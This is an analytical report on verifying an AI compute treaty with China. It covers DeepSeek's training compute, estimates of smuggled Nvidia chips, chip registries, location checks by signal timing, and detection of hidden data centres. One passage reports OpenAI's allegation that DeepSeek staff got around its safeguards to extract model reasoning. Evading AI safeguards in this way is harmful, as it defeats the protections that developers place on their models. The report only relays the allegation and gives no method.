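DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave no figure for compute. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek left it out deliberately, because it would have shown that the company had more chips than people thought. But Amodei thought making R1 from V3 had probably been "very cheap", because this kind of reinforcement learning was new and small amounts still brought large gains.

In September 2025 DeepSeek reported a cost of about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning. At $2 an hour, this is 147,000 GPU-hours, around 5 percent of V3's total. If the figure is right, Amodei was closer to the truth. But like the $5.576 million figure for V3, it covers only one stage of the work, so quoting it as the cost of R1 leaves out the cost of V3.

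These figures cover the compute used in particular runs, not DeepSeek's total stock of chips. Nvidia defended DeepSeek on the legal point, describing its work as "fully export control compliant". Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Allen observed that a Chinese company admitting to using H100s would be confessing to something illegal under American law, so DeepSeek would have a reason to hide any it had.

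### How Congress used the numbers

The bipartisan House Select Committee on China took up the case in April 2025. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), its leaders announced that DeepSeek had reportedly used over 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been obtained in circumvention" of export controls. The 60,000 figure is the SemiAnalysis estimate with the A100s included. On that estimate, DeepSeek would have needed smugglers only for the 10,000 H100s, because it could have obtained the other 50,000 chips legally.

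By the spring of 2025, a research newsletter, expert testimony and a congressional investigation had all given the same estimate of DeepSeek's chip stock. Two of them were repeating the third's estimate, so together they amounted to one piece of evidence.

In January 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about records it had obtained from Nvidia. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, quoted an internal Nvidia document, according to which V3 had needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours". The quoted sentence appears word for word in DeepSeek's own report, so Nvidia's staff had probably copied it, and the document is probably not independent confirmation of the figure. The letter's claim that Nvidia engineers helped DeepSeek train efficiently on H800s is more informative. If they did, people outside China knew a good deal about how DeepSeek used its chips, and a treaty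 could draw on such people as witnesses.

The committee also accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. The committee called improper distillation "highly likely" in its report, but stated as fact in its press release that DeepSeek had "exploited U.S. AI models". Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models, but Amodei took no position. V3's report mentions distillation only from DeepSeek's own R1 series.

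The calculation could be right even if the accusation is true, because DeepSeek's chips would have done the same number of operations whoever wrote the text they were processing. But some of V3's or R1's ability would then have come from compute that OpenAI had used, which no inspector in a Chinese data centre could count.

### The chips behind DeepSeek's 2026 models

In February 2026, two months before DeepSeek released its next major models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a dispute began over the chips used to train them. A senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than Hopper and which American rules bar from China. According to the story, which The Straits Times published as *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official added that the chips were probably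 in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would probably remove the technical traces of them.

All of this came from one unnamed person, who would not explain how the government knew. DeepSeek did not respond to the agency. Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry was not aware of the circumstances. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a White House official under Biden, argued that companies that break export controls cannot be expected to honour conditions on how they use chips. The episode is better evidence of what Chinese companies can obtain than of whether China would comply with a treaty, since China never agreed to the American controls.

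Public technical evidence appeared in November, when Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, based the analysis only on parameters that Chinese companies had released. Before training, a developer fills the model with pseudo-random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called the seed. The arrangement of the numbers depends on how many processor cores the chip has, and training leaves a few of the numbers almost unchanged. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and arrangements for ones that reproduced these surviving numbers.

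DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro both matched Blackwell chips, as did four models from three other Chinese companies. In a search of that size, luck alone should produce a best match of about 8 standard deviations, but the strongest match for each of the six models was at least 49. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a physical test on V4-Flash in which a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of parameters, while an H100 could not reproduce them.

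A match does not prove that a model was trained on a particular kind of chip, because a developer could create the starting numbers on one kind and train on another. It does not prove smuggling either, because the chips might be in a foreign data centre that the company rents. According to Soha, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the work, but DePue did not name them, and by mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The unnamed official is still the only source for the location in Inner Mongolia.

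For V3, the method confirms only that the chips were from the Hopper generation, because an H800 leaves the same pattern as an H100. It therefore cannot show whether DeepSeek used smuggled H100s.

If DePue is right, DeepSeek left at least one trace in place, despite the official's prediction. It may not repeat the mistake, because the method identifies the chip that generated the starting numbers, and a developer who knows this can generate them on a permitted chip.

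Unemployment Labs also estimated the size of the clusters, using the same six-operations formula and assuming that chips ran at 35 percent of their peak. For V3 this gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek declared. For V4-Pro the best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, though it could be anywhere from 750 to 6,000. That eightfold range is enough to show that the run was large, but it would be of limited use to an inspector checking an inventory of chips.

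### What each side can take from it

The best evidence for sceptics of verification is that, nearly two years after V3 appeared, there is still no public proof of whether DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s or none. It was one of the most closely studied AI companies in the world, examined by congressional investigators, several research firms and rival developers. Intelligence agencies may know more, but outsiders cannot assess claims that an unnamed official declines to explain.

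Advocates of verification can answer that nobody in this dispute had a right to inspect anything. DeepSeek had no duty to declare its chips, and it had reasons to look efficient and to avoid trouble with American law. Outsiders still managed to test its account of the training run and identify the generation of its chips. Treaty inspectors could ask for records of the GPU hours and training tokens, the two numbers that outsiders had to take on trust.

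I find the advocates' answer convincing for declared laboratories but much less so for secret ones. Every successful check depended on DeepSeek's decision to publish. Without the parameters, nobody could have confirmed the 37 billion figure, and DePue would have had nothing to search. A covert project would release no model and make no claim about a training run that could be tested. Outsiders would have to find out how many chips it had and where they were, which they failed to do for DeepSeek.

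Amodei's essay offers the strongest reassurance on that point. He argued that China could hide $1 billion of economic activity but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that export controls were never meant to keep out a few tens of thousands of chips. Export controls can tolerate a leak of that size, but it might be too large for a treaty.

### Would V3 have breached the limit?

V3 would have been illegal under the MIRI draft. DeepSeek would have had to overstate its token count more than threefold for that to change, which is implausible. The cluster that trained V3 was also 128 times the size the draft allows outside declared sites.

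At 3.7 days per trillion tokens, V3 passed the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold after about 17 days, with more than five weeks of the main training stage left. A verifier who needed two months to find the cluster would have found it after training was over. The cluster had 2,048 chips, which puts it between the 1,000-chip size that the drafters say is unclear to detect and the 10,000-chip size that they expect to be fairly easy to find.

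R1 is a closer case. The draft bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. If the 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning ran at V3's speed, they used about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the limit. But in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time writing answers, which often uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does. If the chips averaged less than a fifth of their 16-bit peak speed, R1 would have been within the limit. Two inspectors with the same records could therefore disagree about whether R1 broke the treaty, unless negotiators had agreed beforehand how to count FLOP.

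V4-Pro would almost certainly have been over the limit as well. NVIDIA lists it as having 49 billion active parameters, so its training would reach 10²⁴ FLOP after 3.4 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of the number DeepSeek used for V3.

The result changes if the violations that matter start at 10²⁶ FLOP, the higher of the two levels considered earlier. V3 used about 3 percent of that. Its declared cluster would have needed four and a half years to reach that level at the speed DeepSeek achieved, about 340 trillion operations a second on each chip. This is roughly a third of the speed the MIRI drafters assume for an H100. A project with DeepSeek's software and H800s would therefore need about 28,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in four months, instead of the 10,000 that the drafters' assumption implies.

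The stock SemiAnalysis estimated is not far below that. Its 20,000 H800s and H100s would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about five and a half months if DeepSeek could have used them all for one run at the same speed. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek declared for V3 were far too few for such a run. Whether DeepSeek could have attempted one depended on the part of its stock that outsiders never managed to count.

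## How many AI chips are uncounted, and could they be tracked?

Counting all the AI chips in China is easier in one respect than counting DeepSeek's, because investigators can follow chips out of the legal supply chain without knowing which company ended up with them. The most detailed public attempt, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

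The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, comparable to what Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. It is also about a third of China's compute, the share that Feith cited to the Senate. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories, so smuggled chips could make up from a fifth to more than half of its stock.

The width of the range matters more to a verifier than its middle. The range is 1.3 million H100e wide, while a four-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10,000 to 28,000 chips, depending on how fast they run. Sceptics are therefore right that the uncertainty currently exceeds the size of a dangerous cluster, by a factor of at least 45.

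### Counting from both ends

Smugglers have to divert each chip from the legal supply chain outside China and then sell it inside China. Epoch AI modelled the two steps separately to see whether the totals would roughly agree.

The diversion model starts from public allegations in indictments and investigative journalism, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The group lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment has the largest effect on the result. The group assumes that journalists and investigators notice about a quarter of all diversion, by rough analogy with tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). The report uses a range of 10 to 80 percent, although one of its notes gives the upper end as 60.

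Because the detection rate is so uncertain, dividing by it produces a very wide range. If 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips reached China, the total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.3 million at 10 percent, and about 160,000 at 80 percent. The full simulation, which also varies the other inputs, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI thinks detection rates are higher for chips than for some other illicit goods, because catching a regular smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. That is sensible, but the group admits that the evidence is not enough to tell whether the rate is closer to 10 percent or 80 percent.

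The resale model multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted American chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. The model assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It sets a higher ceiling for the months of 2025 when the US government blocked even the H20. It also adds about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a middleman. The result is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

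The published figure is a weighted average of the two models. Epoch AI points out that averaging by itself narrows the range. The narrower range is justified only if the models are wrong for different reasons, but they may share the same error, since both depend on how much of the trade a few newspapers happened to uncover.

### Two unproven cases

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the allegations on the list.

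Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with it, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100 equivalents, went to a front company that was diverting servers to China. The prosecutors trace only $510 million of those servers to China, in April and May 2025, but they also allege that the front company diverted most of what it ordered. The model therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

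Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are, and the model allows for none, some or all of them having reached China. Senator Pete Ricketts raised concerns about the company again in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but added no evidence about the missing chips.

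In April 2026 Epoch AI said that most of the allegations on its list had not been proven in court. If both of these cases proved baseless, the list's total would fall to about 30,000 H100e and the diversion estimate would collapse. The resale estimate would still hold, because it rests mostly on what sellers in China told reporters.

The other cases on the list are much smaller, such as one of 1,776 H100s, which is supported by a plea deal. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a July 2026 paper from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified at least 56 restricted chips in six and a half months of contracts from Chinese universities and research institutes. Purchases on that scale would not threaten a treaty, but a single large shipment could. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), said in Transformer's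 *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that some shipments contain 10,000 chips and go straight into a data centre.

### Do other estimates agree?

Grunewald and Tim Fist made an earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They put the number of chips that smugglers brought into China in 2024 at 140,000, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, used their figure as a starting point for 2025. Epoch AI compared the results with its own:

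| Median estimate | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e in both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The chip counts are fairly close. The gap widens in H100e because Epoch AI assumes smugglers were bringing in newer models, with Blackwells making up about half the chips in 2025. Each median also lies well inside the other's range. But the agreement is weak confirmation, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and the resale model takes its method and several inputs from CNAS. Several published figures for DeepSeek's 50,000 chips also rest on one piece of work.

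### Chips that nobody smuggled

The smuggling estimate leaves out two other sources of compute that a verifier would have to consider.

China makes its own AI chips, and the companies that make them keep their accounts in China. Feith cited low and high estimates of Huawei's 2026 output that differ by 98,000 B300-equivalents. In Epoch AI's tables, a B200, a close relative of the B300, works out to about 2.5 H100e. If a B300 counts for at least as much, the gap for Huawei alone is at least 245,000 H100e. Other Chinese firms, such as Cambricon, also design AI chips, and Transformer mentioned reports in 2025 that China aimed to triple its AI chip production the following year.

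Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. American rules generally allowed this until November 2026, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that an operator may also need a licence to start using chips it already has to serve such a customer.

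Rented chips are easier to track than smuggled ones, because the owner knows where they are and bills customers for using them. Auditors could check how much capacity a cloud company supplied to each customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide to checks that the United States could introduce within about a year, includes this among its ten methods and rates its effectiveness as medium. The audits would also need the help of the country where the data centre is located, so a treaty between the United States and China alone would not be enough to audit data centres in Malaysia, for example.

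### Chip accounting, step by step

Chip accounting would replace these estimates with bookkeeping. Avellar and Grunewald describe several of its components for enforcing export controls, and they think the same methods could support an international agreement. Under a treaty, it could work like this:

1. Inspectors obtain production records from the few factories that make advanced AI processors, and compare them with sales of the specialised memory that these chips need. A factory that under-reported its output would have to explain where the memory went.
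2. Chip designers and server builders hand over sales records with serial numbers, so that every chip has a known first owner.
3. Owners declare which chips they hold and where, and report every sale, move and breakdown.
4. Inspectors visit declared sites and check a random sample of serial numbers.
5. Inspectors subtract the chips at declared sites, and those whose destruction they have confirmed, from the number made. Somebody then has to explain the remainder.

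Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for plutonium and call the result "material unaccounted for". Chips are easier to count in one respect, because they are separate objects and a count of them can be exact, whereas plutonium sticks to pipes and instruments measure it with some error.

Inspectors would need to account for roughly 99 percent of the chips or better. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that China has almost two million H100 equivalents, so 10,000 H100s are about 0.5 percent of its stock and 28,000 are about 1.5 percent. To catch any breach of the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP ban, inspectors would have to find about 100 chips, which is too few to detect with any realistic bookkeeping.

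Sampling makes 99 percent less daunting. Suppose all of China's chips are on a register and 0.5 percent are missing from their declared sites. Each serial number an inspector picks at random has a 99.5 percent chance of belonging to a chip that is where it should be. The chance that all 600 chips picked are where they should be is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So 600 random checks across the country would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

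Breakdowns make chips harder to track. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, China would lose about 9,000 H100e a year even if it complied with a treaty, nearly as many as a country would need to build a dangerous cluster in secret. A treaty would have to require owners to keep every broken chip until an inspector had seen it, because otherwise a government could report working chips as broken.

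China would face the same problem on a larger scale when checking the United States. A 1 percent error in the figure Feith cited for American output in 2026 alone would be about 69,000 B300-equivalents.

### Why start at the factory?

Sampling works only for chips that are on the register. Chips are easiest to register at the factory, where a few companies handle all of them and each gets a serial number. Nvidia then sells to large customers, to server builders such as Supermicro and Dell, and to a few big distributors, who sell on to many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think that following the paperwork for every chip through this network would not be feasible. Under American law, Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it has reason to know that the reseller plans to break the rules. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually happens during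 resale. A shell company or distributor in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears.

A smuggled chip is therefore easy to trace up to its first sale but hard to trace to the rack where it runs. Records can show that chips are missing from a third country long before anyone can find them in China. For example, comparing Megaspeed's imports with the chips at its sites left 50,000 unaccounted for, and nobody had to visit China to calculate this. The comparison could not show where those chips had gone or whether there was an innocent explanation.

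The US government does not yet keep the records that would make tracking chips routine. Its export files show cumulative shipments, and most foreign buyers are not required to keep inventory logs for US authorities. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners. They warn that covering re-exports would require cooperation from foreign governments, which may not always be available.

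Chinese cooperation would change the accounting mainly because China could declare the smuggled chips. Smugglers hide chips from American officials, not from Beijing, and many of the 660,000 H100e probably run in ordinary commercial data centres. If the United States agreed not to punish past smuggling, China could list those chips by serial number, and each one would account for a chip missing from another country's records. Any chips still missing after the deadline would be ones that China might be hiding. Forgiving years of violations would be politically hard for Washington.

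China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors, because American companies' records do not include Huawei's chips. It would have to explain discrepancies, which it has no duty to do today. A government that planned to cheat could declare most of its smuggled chips and hide 20,000, and inspectors would notice only if records from Malaysia, Singapore and every other transit country were nearly complete.

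### Inspections that cannot be staged

According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors also allege in the Supermicro indictment that the defendants tried to fool inspectors by filling a site with non-working replica servers, which had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the visit. If this is true, companies that wanted only profit went to considerable trouble to pass a spot check, and a state could do far more.

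Inspectors can detect a replica by testing the chip instead of reading its label. Modern AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that replicas lack, so a working chip can prove its identity when an inspector switches it on. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests, in which the verifier picks a serial number and the owner must send that chip to a nearby embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This would be hard to do if the chip were in another country. They rate this method as highly effective but untried.

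Tamper-evident seals would save inspectors from recounting everything. After checking a server, an inspector could close it with a seal that breaks visibly if anyone opens the case, and would only have to check the seal on the next visit. Nuclear inspectors use the same principle when they put cameras in tamper-evident housings. A seal cannot stop anyone from moving the whole server, so it would have to be combined with a camera or a location check.

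### Timing a signal

Location verification would check where a chip is without anyone visiting it. Satellite positioning is a poor choice, because the signals struggle to reach the inside of a data centre and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. The leading alternative depends on the speed of light. A signal in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km in a millisecond, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* derives a limit from this:

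greatest distance in km = one-way travel time in milliseconds × 200

The verifier sets up a server in a known place, called a landmark. The landmark sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows that this particular chip replied. If the round trip took 1 millisecond, the signal spent at most half a millisecond travelling in each direction. At 200 km per millisecond, the chip is within 0.5 × 200 = 100 km of the landmark. Several landmarks each give a circle like this, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

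Internet traffic takes detours. IAPS gives the example of data travelling from Moscow to New York through Stockholm and Munich, which covers 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. Because detours make a chip look farther away than it is, a slow reply shows little about where the chip is, though a fast reply still proves that it is near.

For export controls, it is enough to prove that a chip is near an approved place. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur. The closest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 km away, so a chip there would need at least 19 milliseconds to reply by fibre to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. A chip that replies in 3 milliseconds is within 300 km and cannot be in China. The test is harder near a border. Seoul is only 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao.

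No signal can travel faster than light, so a determined cheat would look for weaknesses elsewhere in the system. If the verifier estimates distance from the speed of ordinary traffic, an unusually direct private cable can make a chip look closer than it is. The verifier can rule this out by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, but honest chips would then have to reply faster to prove they are within the same distance. IAPS's rough experiments suggest that more than half of honest chips might fail this stricter test.

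An attacker could also take control of a landmark and falsify its measurements. Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key and use it to make another device in the approved place impersonate the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by hardware features instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

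How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is cheating. IAPS thinks that combining location checks with a chip registry would make large-scale faking impractical for most non-state opponents. Against opponents who have large resources and do not mind discovery, it says the software or hardware would have to be provably secure. IAPS places the harder cases of treaty verification in this category. No existing AI chip is provably secure, and a treaty with China would have to work against this kind of opponent.

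A simpler way to cheat is to disconnect the chips. Location verification could not find a covert data centre whose chips did not reply to any landmark. But the verifier would learn the serial numbers of the chips that had stopped replying and where each one had last reported. In a treaty, location checks would mainly make chip accounting faster.

Frequent location checks would reveal missing chips sooner than periodic declarations. Under the MIRI draft, states would update their registers every 90 days. If 10,000 H100s disappeared the day after an update, the next update would reveal the gap on day 90, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP started on those chips immediately would finish around day 117. The other government would have less than a month to respond. With weekly location checks, it would have more than three months.

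### Chips in crates and chips already sold

Signal timing cannot locate a chip in a shipping crate, because the chip has no power or network connection and cannot reply. If the chip were diverted in transit, no one would notice until it failed to arrive. A battery-powered tracker in the crate could cover this period. It would help against careless smugglers, but anyone who opened the crate could remove the tracker or send it on without the chips.

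Chips that customers already own are a larger problem, but many of them have the necessary hardware, since researchers have demonstrated signal timing on the H100. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that a software update would cost less than $1 million and could take as little as six months. A worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, also a small sum for an industry of this size.

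But the owner has to install the update and keep it installed, and a smuggler's customer in China would have no reason to install it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's protection against returning to older software is probably not secure enough, so a reliable system might need new chips. The paper estimates that signal timing would take two to four years to develop.

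### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

A bipartisan group of American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, the bill that Feith supported, in May 2025. It would require chipmakers to track their processors and report suspected diversion to the government, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

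The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, has said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology works on a global scale before any law required it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, called this a catch-22, because only global deployment could provide the proof.

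By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final version.

The law may not lead to signal timing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version the committee approved in March, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips and lets it choose the type. Periodic on-site audits would qualify. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so owners could move chips before a scheduled visit. This is a good objection, though the Commerce Department could still choose surprise inspections. If the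 final text keeps the one-year deadline, the requirement would take effect around the end of 2027.

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a voluntary program for customers to monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the program for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The rule is aimed at companies like Megaspeed. The program lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for American government audits. At the time of the announcement it covered just over 100,000 chips, a small number compared with the millions Nvidia sells each year. Nvidia has not published any test of how well the program works when a customer tries to cheat.

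For a treaty, it also matters who makes the software. Chinese authorities raised questions in 2025 about the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company denied that they contained hidden switches or back doors. Beijing would probably not accept an American company's software to check its compliance, and Washington would not trust a Huawei version. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any check built into a chip. The two governments would have to examine a shared design together, and they have not started.

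### Old chips and new ones

Accounting does not resolve sceptics' doubts about chips already in China. Their number is uncertain by more than a million H100e, location checks cannot be used on them, and only a voluntary Chinese declaration would narrow the range by much. Chip failures will not solve the problem soon either. At a failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, 96 percent of today's chips would still work after ten years, though older hardware may well fail more often. Newer chips will be faster, but a compute limit is a fixed number of operations, and an H100 will perform as many operations per second in 2030 as it does now.

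A verifier would therefore have to assume that China could keep tens of thousands of chips outside the register, and would have to rely on finding the building they are in.

American chips that have not yet been made would be easier to track. A registry that starts at the factory, random checks using cryptographic keys and regular location signals could together reveal within weeks that 10,000 chips had disappeared. None of this needs a scientific breakthrough, and most of it could operate outside China without Beijing's consent. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act and the Commerce Department enforces it strictly, much of the system could exist by 2028. Both conditions are uncertain, and smugglers would still get some chips through. Losing a few hundred at a time would matter little unless one buyer collected them.

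How long this advantage lasts will depend on China's own chip production. The more of its own chips China makes, the less outsiders can learn about its total from American companies' accounts. Inspectors could count chips in Chinese factories as easily as in Taiwanese ones, but they would need a treaty to get in. Without one, outsiders can estimate output from the manufacturing equipment that China buys abroad. ASML still expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so for now Western governments can question the companies that sell a good part of that equipment.

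## Could a large AI data centre be hidden?

With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, 10,000 H100s fill a little over 300 racks, which would fit in a hall the size of a supermarket. A state that had kept that many chips off a treaty's register would need a hall that size, about as much electricity as 12,000 American homes use, a way to remove the heat, and several months without anyone asking to inspect the building.

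The sceptics' case is strongest when a cheating state can choose the site. China could put the chips in a factory that already draws hundreds of megawatts (MW), where another 13 MW would attract little notice. It could build underground or on a military base, where fences and guards are normal and no government readily admits foreign inspectors. It could also divide the chips among twenty unremarkable buildings linked by fibre, so that no single site stood out.

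Some supporters of verification accept much of this. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart think that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips, so they advise governments to put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret data centres. The main disagreement is about clusters several times that size.

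### Where the two best-known claims come from

People who doubt that anyone could find a hidden data centre often repeat a remark by Dylan Patel, whose firm SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's chip stock. In *@Asianometry & Dylan Patel*, a 2024 podcast interview, he was asked how quickly China could build the world's largest AI data centre. He doubted that outsiders would notice, because China builds so many factories and power plants that a gigawatt is "a drop in the bucket". He gave the example of an aluminium mill that draws more than 5 gigawatts. He did not know whether anyone could tell if China stopped making aluminium there and ran AI chips instead, since other mills could make up the lost output.

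This was Patel's informed guess in conversation, and it covered only electricity and aluminium, not cooling equipment, deliveries or staff. Jon Y, the other guest, objected that a larger and more centralised project would attract more attention. But a cluster of 100,000 H100s would use less than 3 percent of the mill's electricity, so the mill could keep making aluminium.

The other claim concerns a building site of about 1,500 acres in south-west Beijing. In January 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of the site, which American officials believed would hold wartime bunkers for China's leaders. Taiwan News, relaying the report, quoted Renny Babiarz, a former American imagery analyst, who saw "several possible underground facilities" but wanted more data. A former US intelligence official thought the site would replace an older command centre in the hills nearby, according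 to Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon*.

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council writing in a personal capacity, added the link to AI in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He argued that the site's military purpose would justify heavy security, and that a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He wrote that there was "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" there, but that a government with a covert programme would conceal the evidence. On that reasoning, finding no evidence could never count against his claim. He also compared the site with the 92 acres of a data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana, but that figure is the floor area of Meta's buildings, and the land around them is larger than the Beijing site.

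The episode is more useful as a test of satellite imagery. Construction probably began in mid-2024, so analysts noticed a secret military project within about seven months, but they could not establish what was under it.

### Electricity

To find AI chips by their power use, a verifier would first need to know how much power they draw. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and networking. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 MW for 5,000 H100s implies 120 MW for 100,000. A value between these two totals, 130 MW, is accurate enough here.

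Newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year, so three years later the same computing power would need:

130 MW ÷ (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6) ≈ 32 MW

The same calculation for smaller clusters gives:

| H100-equivalents | Why the size matters | Power with H100s | Power with chips three years newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Breaks the MIRI draft's ban in four months | 0.13 MW | 0.03 MW |
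| 2,048 | The cluster DeepSeek declared for V3 | 2.7 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 10,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP in four months, at the drafters' assumed speed | 13 MW | 3 MW |
| 28,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP in four months, at DeepSeek's speed | 36 MW | 9 MW |
| 100,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP in four months, at the drafters' assumed speed | 130 MW | 32 MW |

In 2023 the world had about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 MW, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. More than 80 percent of the electricity that data centres use goes to work other than AI. So even if a verifier had an accurate power reading for every large building in China, a secret AI site drawing 32 MW would be one of a long list of data centres, most of them legitimate. The list would be much longer for sites below 10 MW, and a site hidden in a factory would not be on it.

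Getting the readings is also difficult. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest stealing data from the grid operator or installing instruments that measure the grid directly. They point out that economists have used electricity consumption to question China's growth figures, because a growing economy should use more power. A verifier could similarly compare the electricity Patel's mill uses with the metal it produces. This would catch a mill that had stopped production, but not one that gave up 3 percent of its power.

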